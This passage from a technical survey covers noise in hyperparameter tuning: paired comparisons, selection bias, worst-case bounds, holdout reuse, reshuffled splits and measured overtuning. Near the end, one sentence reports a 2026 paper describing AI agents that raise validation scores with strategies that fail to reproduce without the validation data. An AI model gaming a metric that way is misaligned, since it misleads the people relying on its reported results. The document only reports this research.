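The example above treats the errors of different configurations as unrelated, which is too pessimistic. Every configuration answers the same 180 validation questions. If those questions happen to be hard, all the scores fall together and the order doesn't change. What matters for ranking is the error in the difference between two configurations, A and B:

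variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n

The variances and the covariance are over questions. The covariance is positive when A and B tend to get the same questions right.

For right-or-wrong questions, there is a simpler form. The difference on any one question is 1, 0 or −1, and its square is 1 exactly when one configuration is right and the other wrong. If that happens on a share r of questions, and the true gap between the configurations is Δ, then

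variance of the difference = (r − Δ²) / n

Δ² is usually tiny, so the noise depends almost entirely on how often one configuration gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. The table applies this to the 180 validation questions. The last column uses the same correlation formula but replaces each squared standard error with half the variance of the difference between two configurations' scores, because sampling error shared by all configurations doesn't affect the correlation.

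| Questions where both are right or both wrong | Standard error of the difference, in points | Chance that a configuration 2 points better gets the higher score | Validation–test correlation among the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (unrelated answers) | 4.7 | 66% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 73% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 89% | 0.56 |

Real models tend to get the same examples right and wrong much more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% for unrelated mistakes. Models from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, were also much more similar than chance would produce. In an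 automated search over architectures, 20 randomly chosen candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% for unrelated mistakes.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p)/n, half what it would be if the two models' answers were unrelated. At 28% accuracy, that corresponds to the 80% row. Neighbouring points on a merging grid blend the same models in slightly different proportions, so they probably agree more often than two arbitrary language models do.

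Very similar configurations can be harder to rank than moderately similar ones, even though the difference in their accuracy is measured with less noise. Two configurations that agree on 95% of questions can't differ by more than 5 points in accuracy. As the share of disagreements shrinks, the largest possible gap shrinks in proportion, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of that share. However, choosing the wrong configuration loses less accuracy when the two are very similar.

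The order of models with similar scores can be uncertain even on large benchmarks. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Three of the eight score gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons.

Some of the noise comes from the model's answers rather than the choice of questions, because a language model that samples its answers at random can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

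The gain can be larger for paired differences between similar models, because pairing has already removed most of the noise from question difficulty. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Someone who has only 180 validation questions but has computation to spare could therefore reduce the noise in the ranking by sampling several answers to each question. This doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to a given question.

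### Why the winner's score is too high

The configuration with the best validation score is usually both good and lucky. In the model with unrelated errors, the share of a configuration's validation lead over the average that reflects true quality is expected to be q² / (q² + s_v²). This share is 69% when true quality varies by 5 points and 8% when it varies by 1. The following results combine these shares with the expected maximum of 100 or 10 normal draws.

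| | 100 configurations, quality varies by 5 points | 10 configurations, quality varies by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's validation score minus its true quality | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Winner's true quality, above the average configuration | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Best true quality available, above the average configuration | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| True quality lost by the choice | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The exaggeration, or meta-overfitting, is about 5 points in both columns, yet the search captures 83% of the possible gain in one and only 29% in the other. Meta-overfitting of this size can therefore occur with a very useful search or a nearly useless one. Pairing reduces both the exaggeration and the loss, because luck shared by all configurations doesn't affect which one wins.

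This bias does not make the choice of configuration worse when every score is equally noisy. The best estimates of the configurations' true quality then come from shrinking every score toward the average by the same proportion, which leaves the order unchanged.

When configurations are tested on different numbers of questions, the highest-scoring one may not be the best choice. Suppose the average configuration scores 28 and true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points. One configuration scores 34 on 180 questions, and another scores 33 on 720. The best estimates of their true quality are 32.1 and 32.5, so the second is the better choice. Searches that evaluate some configurations on fewer questions than others can run into this problem.

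Comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline on validation data is also misleading. In the 100-configuration case, the tuned method would get nearly 5 points from luck, and the baseline, with only one try, would get none on average.

### What a worst-case guarantee allows

These figures are averages under a convenient model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the standard guarantee that makes no assumption about the spread of true quality or the similarity of configurations. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one score is far from its true value. The union bound then adds up that chance over all k configurations:

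probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n))

For 100 configurations and 180 questions, ε is 0.152, so with 95% confidence every score is within about 15 points of its true value. The top-scoring configuration could be overrated by 15 points and the truly best one underrated by 15, so the bound only guarantees that choosing the top scorer loses no more than about 30 points. That guarantee is worthless when accuracy is around 28%. Reducing ε to 1 point would take about 41,500 questions.

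The number of configurations, k, affects ε much less than the number of questions does, because k appears inside a logarithm. Going from 100 to 10,000 configurations raises ε only from 15 to 19 points.

The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including the noisiest possible ones. Using the actual standard error and a normal distribution lowers it from 15 points to about 12. The union bound also adds up the configurations' risks of error without subtracting the overlap, which makes the result much looser when their answers are similar. Most importantly, the guarantee covers the absolute error of all 100 scores, but choosing well requires only roughly accurate differences between the leading contenders and the best configuration. If every serious contender agrees with the best configuration on 90% of questions, a paired calculation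 with a normal approximation limits the loss to about 8 points at 95% confidence.

Mania and colleagues tightened the union bound by using the similarity between models. If two models nearly always succeed and fail together, one can hardly be very lucky while the other is not, so a cluster of similar models counts almost as one. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the ordinary bound guarantees errors within 1 point for 257,397 models at once, and theirs covers about four times as many. But ε depends on the number of configurations only through its logarithm, so dividing that number by four in the 180-question example would only reduce ε from 15 points to 14. Similarity helps far more through the paired differences.

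With enough data, the choice does become nearly optimal. Gong and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Optimal Neural Networks*, prove that for a finite set of configurations, the ratio of the chosen neural network's prediction risk to the lowest available risk approaches 1 as the training and validation sets grow. The excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the lowest risk stays above some positive level. The theorem requires that the lowest risk not fall to zero too quickly, which rules out a configuration that learns the target perfectly. It gives no constants for a particular sample size, and it guarantees a risk close to the lowest one but not that the search will select the best configuration.

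### When each trial depends on earlier scores

The Hoeffding and union bound requires that the candidates be fixed before anyone sees the validation scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent case where this condition often fails, and they show how misleading the validation scores can then become.

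One experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data. The standard error for a classifier fixed in advance would be half a percentage point, so the score was about 26 standard errors too high.

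Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler attack, which submits random guesses at the labels, keeps those with accuracy above 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each kept guess contains a little information about the hidden labels, and the vote combines it. With k trials on n examples, the bias from this attack grows as √(k/n), while the error for candidates fixed in advance grows only as √(log k/n). Going from 100 trials to 10,000 multiplies the attack's bias by 10 and the error for fixed candidates by about 1.4.

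Ordinary tuning is much less at risk of overfitting the validation split, because it selects a configuration rather than building one from the validation answers. If someone fixes a grid of 100 configurations in advance, the bound covers all of them in any search order. Bayesian optimisation on that grid therefore has the same 15-point guarantee as random search, even though it uses earlier scores to choose each trial.

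The guarantee weakens when validation scores influence which candidates are tried, for instance when someone adds a finer grid around the early winner. But two merging coefficients between 0 and 1, set to three decimal places, allow only about a million configurations, and applying the bound to all of them gives 22 points instead of 15. The serious danger comes from searches with far more possible configurations, such as selecting among thousands of attributes or combining many models according to their validation scores.

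Both papers offer a remedy that reveals less about the held-out data. Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' version of the reusable holdout, returns the training score if it is within a threshold of the held-out score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with added noise. This prevented the false discovery in their experiment, but it requires a training score, which the merges that Xu and colleagues tuned don't have.

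Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Only a few such improvements are possible, so an analyst can learn little about the hidden labels, and the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). One version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference. With 180 questions and 90% agreement, that would be about 2.4 points, so the Ladder would not register most of the differences among the leaders.

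Blum and Hardt also suggest why reusing held-out data often does little harm. People who only check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This explanation fits manual tuning better than Bayesian optimisation, which uses every score.

### A bound that includes the shape of the grid

In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) derive a guarantee that, unlike the previous ones, depends on whether the configurations near the best one are almost as good. They studied whether every configuration should be evaluated on the same validation split, as is usual, or on a newly drawn one. Much like the model above, their theory treats each validation error as the true error plus normally distributed noise, but nearby configurations can have similar noise. Regret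 here is the true error of the selected configuration minus that of the best configuration on the whole grid.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ, σ_min | largest and smallest standard deviation of the noise |
| d, J | number of hyperparameters and of configurations |
| κ | how quickly the noise of two configurations stops being alike as they move apart |
| c | curvature, or how steeply true error rises away from the best configuration |
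| η | spacing of the grid, with small values for a dense grid |
| τ | 1 for a fixed split, lower with reshuffling |

The bound is

expected regret ≤ σ√d × (8 + B − A)

B = 48 × (√(1 − τ²) × √(log J) + τ × √(1 + log₊(3κ)))

A = √(1 − τ²) × (σ_min/σ) × √(log₊(σ / (2cη²)))

where log₊ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative. B reflects the risk that a bad configuration wins through luck. A reflects the chance that luck favours one of the good configurations near the best, which reduces regret.

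With a fixed split, noise of 3.3 points and two hyperparameters, the bound is above 260 points on a 100-point scale, so it is useless as a numerical estimate. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that the constants have little practical relevance, and use the bound to see whether each quantity makes tuning harder or easier. More noise and more hyperparameters make it harder. A denser grid doesn't raise the bound when the split is fixed, because neighbouring configurations then have similar noise in their scores. In the formula, A disappears and J drops out of B.

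Reshuffling lowers τ and increases A, and in most cases it also increases B. A can be above zero only if σ is larger than 2cη², which is roughly twice the most that true error can rise within one grid step of the best configuration. So reshuffling can improve the bound only if the noise is large compared with the differences between the best configuration and its neighbours.

Reshuffling the validation split for each configuration seems like a mistake when comparing only two, because it makes the difference between their scores noisier. If 900 examples are available for tuning, separate from the test split, each configuration might train on 720 and be scored on the other 180. When both configurations use the same split and agree on 90% of the validation examples, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. When each gets its own random 180, they share only a fifth of their validation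 examples on average, and the standard error rises to about 4.4 points.

Suppose a search compares two regions of 20 configurations each, with a true accuracy of 30% throughout one region and 28% throughout the other. Each score has a standard error of 3.3 points. If all configurations in a region share the same error on a fixed split, but the two regions' errors are unrelated, the worse region produces the top score about 34% of the time, because one unlucky split lowers the scores of all 20 better configurations together. If reshuffling the split for each configuration made all 40 errors independent, this would happen only about 20% of the time, because at least a few of the better configurations would probably score above their true accuracy.

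Small changes to the example would make reshuffling worse than using a fixed split. If a fixed split shifted both regions by the same amount, the better region would always win, and reshuffling would introduce a 20% risk of choosing the worse one. Reshuffling would do more harm if the peak were sharp. With one good configuration against the 20 worse ones, it would cut the good configuration's chance of winning from 66% to about 13%, because that configuration would have to beat the highest of 20 independent scores.

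Nagler and colleagues tested this reasoning by simulating a search over one hyperparameter. True error followed a parabola, and they varied its curvature, how strongly the noise was correlated between configurations, and the amount of reshuffling, with 10,000 runs for each combination. Reshuffling helped when the curve was fairly flat and the noise was not too strongly correlated. With strong correlation, reshuffling hurt even on flat curves, and on steeper curves it also hurt at weaker correlations. The simulation draws its noise from the same kind of normal model as the theory, so it tests their reading of the bound but not whether real tuning problems behave this way. They address that separately in benchmark experiments on real data.

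The theory also predicts that reshuffling can help or hurt most with a single holdout split. It should make almost no difference in five-fold cross-validation with large samples, because every example is used for validation exactly once however the folds are drawn. The derivation relies on a large-sample approximation and a finite set of candidates, and it largely ignores how a search uses earlier scores to choose later trials. It also assumes that changing one training example barely affects the loss, an assumption that typically fails for measures such as log loss, where one confident mistake can dominate the score.

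## Reanalysis of recorded hyperparameter searches

Theory explains how noise can cause a search to replace a good configuration with a worse one, but not how often this happens on real tasks. Schneider and colleagues estimated this from seven public collections in which other researchers had recorded a validation score and a test score for every configuration they tried. Replaying such a record takes little computing because it only involves going through the configurations in order, noting each new incumbent, and looking up its test score.

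### What the seven collections contain

FCNet, from Klein and Hutter, is the only complete grid. The other six collections contain random draws from a search space. WDTB comes from Grinsztajn and colleagues' comparison of tree-based models with neural networks. The reshuffling collection comes from Nagler and colleagues' benchmark experiments with fixed and redrawn validation splits.

| Collection | Contents | Configurations per search | Number of runs |
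|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | one small neural network, 4 regression data sets | 62,208 | 16 |
| LCBench | one type of neural network, 35 classification data sets | 2,000 | 70 |
| PD1 | optimiser settings for deep networks, 18 tasks | at least 1,300 | 36 |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms, 45 data sets | about 400 | a few hundred |
| TabZilla | 20 tuned algorithms, 176 classification data sets | about 29 | up to 140,800 |
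| TabRepo | 9 algorithms, 175 data sets | at least 30 | up to 4,725 |
| reshuffling | 4 algorithms, 10 binary classification data sets | 500 | 14,400 |

A run is one combination of algorithm, data set, metric and repetition, and most of the run counts come from multiplying the numbers of each. The figures for TabZilla and TabRepo are upper limits, because Schneider and colleagues dropped searches with fewer than 30 configurations.

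### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues compare runs by relative overtuning, which is the fraction of a search's best test improvement over its first configuration that is lost by the end of the search. They call a value above 1 severe because the final configuration then performs worse on the test set than the first. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, a value below 0.1 in 70%, and a value above 1 in about 10%.

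These percentages leave out about 38.5% of runs. Schneider and colleagues exclude every run in which the best gain on test data was below 0.001, or 0.1 points of accuracy, because the ratio is unreliable when the best gain is tiny and undefined when it is zero. These made-up examples show which runs stay in.

| First configuration's test score | Best incumbent's test score | Final incumbent's test score | Relative overtuning | Included? |
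|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 84 | 0 | yes |
| 80 | 84 | 78 | 1.5 | yes |
| 80 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 1.5 | yes |
| 80 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0 | no |
| 80 | 80 | 77 | undefined | no |

The exclusion removes harmless runs, like the one that ends at 80.05, where tuning made almost no difference. It also removes runs that should be in the severe category, like the one that ends at 77, where no later incumbent beat the first configuration and the search lost 3 points.

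The 10% is a share of the 61.5% of runs that were not excluded, so it amounts to about 6% of all runs. If every excluded run had also ended below its starting point, the total would be about 45%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and the published percentages don't narrow the range. Many of the excluded runs probably ended roughly level with their first configuration, which would put the figure well below 45%.

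"Severe" is also a poor guide to how many points a run lost. The runs that end at 79.9 and 78 have the same relative overtuning, but the first lost 0.3 points from its best incumbent and the second lost 6.

Schneider and colleagues removed the default configurations from WDTB and TabZilla, so searches there start from a random configuration. A sensible default is usually harder to beat. Tuning will therefore probably fail to improve on a good default more often than these two collections suggest.

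### Why the collections disagree

FCNet shows almost no overtuning. In TabRepo and reshuffling, more than half of the included runs overtune, and more than 15% do so severely. An overall percentage hides this variation and depends on how many runs each collection contributes. The four smallest collections have only a few hundred runs in total, so TabZilla must be the main reason the overall share of affected runs is as low as 40%. The overall figures therefore largely describe TabZilla's short searches of about 29 random configurations.

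FCNet has by far the longest searches, so trying many configurations doesn't always cause overtuning. This fits the theory, in which the number of configurations matters much less than the amount of validation data. But FCNet has only 16 runs on four data sets, all regression tasks with a single type of network. Reshuffling includes searches with only 500 examples for training and validation together, which leaves 100 for validation under holdout. The collections differ in data size, task, metric, algorithm and search length, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the differences in overtuning.

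The same problem affects comparisons within a collection. In TabRepo, Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning on two-class tasks than on tasks with more classes. But TabRepo scores two-class tasks by ROC AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) and the others by log loss. Either the number of classes or the metric could explain the difference.

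Results for individual algorithms also vary. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was among the algorithms most prone to overtuning in TabRepo and reshuffling. In TabZilla, however, such algorithms were relatively robust to overtuning, and neural networks were more prone to it.

### Noise in the test scores

The collections contain scores on finite test sets, which only estimate true performance. Overtuning is the best score minus the final incumbent's score. Because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, test noise inflates measured overtuning on average.

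A search that tries 500 configurations in random order has about seven incumbents. Suppose all seven are equally good, and any two disagree in correctness on 5% of the 5,000 test examples used in reshuffling. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then 0.32 points. The final incumbent would have the top test score only one time in seven, so six out of seven such searches would seem to overtune. The apparent loss would average 0.3 points over all searches, even though there was no real loss in any of them.

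Real searches are less extreme, because early incumbents are usually worse than later ones. Still, 0.3 points is three times the threshold for including a run, so the threshold doesn't filter out this kind of noise. The effect on relative overtuning is harder to predict, because noise also inflates the best gain in the denominator.

This problem probably affects TabRepo more. Each of its splits uses 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and the validation score comes from predictions on held-out parts of the 90%. The validation score is therefore based on about nine times as many examples as the test score, so some of TabRepo's high rate of overtuning may come from its small test splits rather than from bad hyperparameter choices.

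### What makes overtuning more likely

To separate the possible influences, Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at the 14,400 random searches from the reshuffling study by Nagler and colleagues. The searches covered every combination of four algorithms, three metrics, three data sizes and four validation methods, with ten repetitions on each of ten data sets. Because Nagler and colleagues set these factors, differences between the conditions can be attributed to them, at least on those ten data sets.

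Schneider and colleagues fitted mixed models, which are regressions that give each data set and random seed its own baseline. One model predicts whether a search has any overtuning at a given point, and another predicts the size of the relative overtuning if there is any. A third predicts test regret after 500 tries, measured against the best configuration tried.

The table compares each condition with a reference case that uses elastic net (a regularised linear model), accuracy as the metric, a single holdout split and 500 examples. The first two columns of numbers are exponentials of the published coefficients. For example, CatBoost's coefficient of 1.61 becomes an odds ratio of e^1.61, or 5.0.

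| Change from the reference case | Odds ratio for any overtuning | Relative overtuning, when present, is multiplied by | Change in final test regret, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.0 | 14.8 | +0.7 |
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 8.8 | +0.4 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
| ROC AUC | 2.1 | 0.80 | +1.2 |
| Log loss | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.0 |
| Holdout repeated 5 times | 0.77 | 0.73 | −0.5 |
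| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated 5 times | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 examples | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.53 | 0.66 | −1.0 |

After 500 tries, the fitted chance of overtuning is about 34% for elastic net in the reference case and 72% for CatBoost, so an odds ratio of 5 here means overtuning is about twice as likely, not five times. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halves the odds, but lowers CatBoost's chance only from 72% to 58%.

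The neural network loses more test performance than CatBoost, despite CatBoost's multiplier of 14.8. The network's final regret is 1.2 points above the reference level of 1.1, compared with 0.7 points above for CatBoost. CatBoost's multiplier is probably high because tuning it brings only small gains, so even a modest loss is large in proportion. The regret column is therefore more useful for choosing a configuration.

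Accuracy leads to overtuning less often than the other two metrics, but the losses are larger relative to the gains. It may do so less often because accuracy on 100 validation examples can take only 101 values, so many configurations tie and the search changes its incumbent less often.

Longer searches are more likely to overtune, but the effect levels off. In the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning are 2.1 times their starting value after 250 tries and about the same after 500. The curve is a rough description, because it gives the reference case a 20% chance of overtuning at the start, before the search has had any incumbent to replace.

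Better validation leads to a better choice of configuration, but more of its benefit comes from a more accurate estimate of the test score. In the reference case, the winner's validation score overstates its test score by 3.0 points, and final test regret is 1.1 points. Five-fold cross-validation reduces the overstatement by 2.0 points and the regret by 0.6.

In the models, each factor has the same effect regardless of the others, which can't be right for test regret. For elastic net with 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation, the coefficients add up to a regret of −0.7 points, but regret against the best configuration tried can't be negative. The gain from cross-validation must therefore shrink when data is plentiful.

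Most p-values are below 0.001, but they mean little here. The model for the size of overtuning uses over 260,000 observations from at most 14,400 searches, and observations from the same search are far from independent. Schneider and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and caution that with this much data even negligible effects can be statistically significant.

### Bayesian optimisation, early stopping and reshuffling

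Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 tries with ROC AUC as the metric. Overtuning was slightly more frequent with HEBO (odds ratio 1.09) and SMAC3 (odds ratio 1.21) than with random search, but when it occurred, its relative size was about a quarter smaller.

HEBO also had 0.2 points less test regret than random search, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference. Schneider and colleagues take HEBO's result as a sign that it finds configurations that generalise better. But this regret compares each incumbent only with other configurations from the same search, so if Bayesian optimisation tries many similar, good configurations, regret can be low simply because the alternatives perform similarly. For searches that try different configurations, they themselves advise comparing final test scores as well.

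They followed that advice for early stopping, the one part of the study that required new searches. The stopping rule ends a HEBO search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the incumbent's validation score. It cut the odds of overtuning by about 42%, but the final test score was worse nearly as often as it was better. Some searches stopped before switching to a worse configuration, while others stopped before finding a better one.

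Reshuffling, which draws a new validation split for each configuration, raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% across all conditions and made no clear difference to test regret. With a single holdout split and ROC AUC as the metric, however, it lowered the odds by 23% and test regret by 0.6 points. The theory also predicts that reshuffling matters most with a single holdout split.

In the same setting, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting by 5.5 points, making the winning configuration's validation score much less accurate. Anyone who judged reshuffling by the gap between validation and test scores would have rejected it, even though it helped the search choose better configurations.

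### Follow-up work in 2026

Schröder, Baratchi and colleagues, including two of the original authors, Bischl and Feurer, describe work on reducing overtuning in an abstract for COSEAL (2026), a workshop on automated machine learning and related topics. They are measuring overtuning again on TabArena, the benchmark that Witting and colleagues used for their regret curves, and testing changes to the validation method, the choice of incumbent and the search itself. Their preliminary results suggest that some remedies work where overtuning is worst, such as with small data sets or holdout, but the same remedies may lower test performance where overtuning is weak or absent.

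Other papers apply the idea to different questions. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ask what happens when researchers tune every model on the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an "agentic version" of overtuning, in which AI agents raise validation scores with strategies that fail to reproduce without the validation data.

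None of the seven collections covers large language models, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for fine-tuning or merging such models. The closest follow-up is a bachelor's thesis on much smaller language models, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026). Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 tries each, using four models with 2 to 33 million parameters. Average overtuning was about 0.04 points on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and 0.28 points on BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about a text). Overtuning was greater on the task with fewer validation examples (1,257 for BoolQ, 8,980 for SST-2), which agrees with the earlier finding about data size.

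Test noise could explain much of these small averages. A random search of 30 tries has about four incumbents. If all four were equally good and any two differed in correctness on 5% of test examples, noise alone would produce average overtuning of 0.29 points on BoolQ's 3,143 test examples and 0.11 points on SST-2's 22,450.

Agbaria also found more overtuning with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, and notes that this appears inconsistent with Schneider and colleagues' results. The two findings may be compatible, because they use different measures. Agbaria averages the raw loss over all searches, including those with no loss, while Schneider and colleagues measure the loss relative to the best gain, and only in searches that overtuned. If Bayesian optimisation finds larger gains, it can lose more points but a smaller share of its gain. Agbaria's thesis is also weak evidence for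 a difference between the search methods, because its data don't meet the assumptions of the significance test it uses.

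## Controlled experiments on tuning and selection

Recorded searches show how often tuning goes wrong, but the collections of searches differ in too many ways to show why. Researchers have also run experiments that change one part of the procedure and hold the rest fixed. These experiments vary the split used to select the winning configuration, the validation method, the search method or the number of hyperparameters.

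### Choosing on the validation split or the test split

Fregonara and colleagues list several well-known image and language models whose published code tunes on the test set, a practice textbooks forbid. To measure the effect, they trained 30 random configurations and compared the one with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

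Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, involve images. MNIST-1D turns handwritten digits into short one-dimensional signals. The other three are language tasks: deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

Every repetition used a new split. Fregonara and colleagues drew the training set from a pool of examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the pool. They then divided the leftover examples at random into a validation split and a test split of equal size. For each repetition they calculated

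gain = best test score among the 30 − test score of the configuration with the best validation score

This gain is also the test regret of validation tuning, measured against the 30 configurations tried. The experiment therefore also shows how much test performance is lost by selecting a configuration on the validation split.

| Benchmark | Examples in each split | Average gain, in points | Range across architectures | Average run-to-run standard deviation | Standard error from the test sample alone |
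|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

In 35 of the 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, which measures how much the validation-tuned model's test score varied over the 30 repetitions. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the gain is small compared with ordinary experimental noise.

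That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the run-to-run variation comes from scoring models on a limited number of test examples. The last column, which applies the earlier standard error formula to each benchmark's average accuracy, nearly matches the column before it. On RTE, a gain of 1.8 points looks modest next to run-to-run variation of 2.3 mainly because accuracy measured on only 509 examples is imprecise. The gain in points is a better guide to whether the choice matters.

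### How much of the gain is luck

The validation and test splits are random halves of the same leftover examples, so swapping them would change nothing on average. The configuration that scores best on the test split therefore has the same expected performance on new data as the one that scores best on the validation split. Choosing the configuration on the test split raises the reported score without producing a better model.

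Fregonara and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 by scoring the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the 0.12-point gain disappeared. Choosing models on CIFAR-10.1 itself gave 86.55%, but that figure is partly luck because the same images were used for selection and scoring.

The symmetry also means that the average gain equals the average meta-overfitting. The best of 30 test scores is, on average, as high as the best of 30 validation scores, so subtracting the validation winner's test score from either gives the same result on average. This only holds because the splits are the same size. With a small validation split and a large test split, as in Xu and colleagues' merging experiments, the two can differ a lot.

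The best of 30 test scores is partly luck, so the average gain is also an upper limit on the real loss from validation tuning. On CIFAR-10, that loss was at most about 0.12 points on average, compared with the truly best of the 30. On RTE, the limit is 1.8 points, but the real loss could be much smaller.

The same configuration performed best on both splits in about 48% of repetitions on CIFAR-10, 40% on MNIST-1D and 12% on MRPC, so in those repetitions there was nothing to gain. The figure would have been 3% if the two splits had ranked the configurations independently. Several configurations may have been almost equally good on MRPC, so the low figure there doesn't mean that validation tuning usually failed.

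Fregonara and colleagues also tuned one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations instead of 30 and 10,000 examples in each split instead of about 736. Their results imply that the validation winner had the top test score in 16 of 30 repetitions, even though it was chosen from more configurations. This result comes from only one network, but it fits the theory, in which more data helps much more than extra configurations hurt.

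The experiment's results may not fully carry over to other searches, because it used only random search and tuned the random seed that sets a network's starting weights along with the other hyperparameters. The winner is therefore partly a lucky training run, and retraining the same settings with another seed may give a different result. The seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the hyperparameters' measured influence on the gain.

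### Rankings of architectures and rankings of configurations

Fregonara and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tuning on the test set changes which architecture looks best. After averaging over the 30 repetitions, the top architecture was the same under both selection rules on every dataset. The full order of the eight architectures was also identical on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one adjacent pair swapped places, which gives a Kendall coefficient of 0.93.

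This holds only if all the architectures are tuned on the same split. When Fregonara and colleagues gave one architecture at a time a test-tuned score and left its competitors with validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 moved up in the ranking.

These coefficients don't show that validation and test scores rank the configurations of one architecture alike. The architectures' average scores on MNIST-1D range from 54% to 65%, while tuning on the test set adds between 0.7 and 1.6 points to each. Adding similar amounts to widely spaced scores doesn't change their order. Averaging over 30 repetitions also removes most of the noise that a practitioner with one split faces. In individual repetitions on MRPC, the two selection rules ordered an average of 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures differently.

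The difference is clearest on MRPC, where the rankings of architectures were nearly identical but the two rules picked the same configuration only about one time in eight. Fregonara and colleagues don't report a rank coefficient between configurations of the same architecture, although it would be easy to calculate from their 36,000 pairs of scores.

### Holdout, cross-validation and reshuffled splits

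Nagler and colleagues instead varied the validation method, partly to test their prediction that reshuffling helps mainly with holdout. They compared how well the chosen configurations performed on test data, which is a simpler question than the one Schneider and colleagues addressed when they reanalysed the same searches with mixed models.

Nagler and colleagues trained on 80% of the tuning data and scored on the other 20% with every validation method, so no method had the advantage of a larger training set. For a given algorithm, they also compared the same 500 random configurations with every method. Whenever a new configuration had the best validation score so far, they retrained it on all the tuning data and recorded its test score.

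With ROC AUC as the metric, more thorough validation led to better final choices. A single fixed holdout split did worst, and its test performance tended to be unstable during the search. Reshuffling the split for each configuration improved holdout enough that its final test performance was, on average, similar to that of ordinary 5-fold cross-validation. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, as the theory predicts. Two reshuffled holdout splits were often competitive with three to five fixed ones.

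Log loss was the exception. Reshuffling rarely helped with this metric, and it usually made the choice worse when data was scarce.

Nagler and colleagues also ran the Bayesian optimisation programs HEBO and SMAC3. Both generally chose better configurations than random search, but their advantage shrank when the splits were reshuffled. The search method may therefore matter less for test performance than the validation procedure. Many comparisons of search methods would not show this because they report only validation scores.

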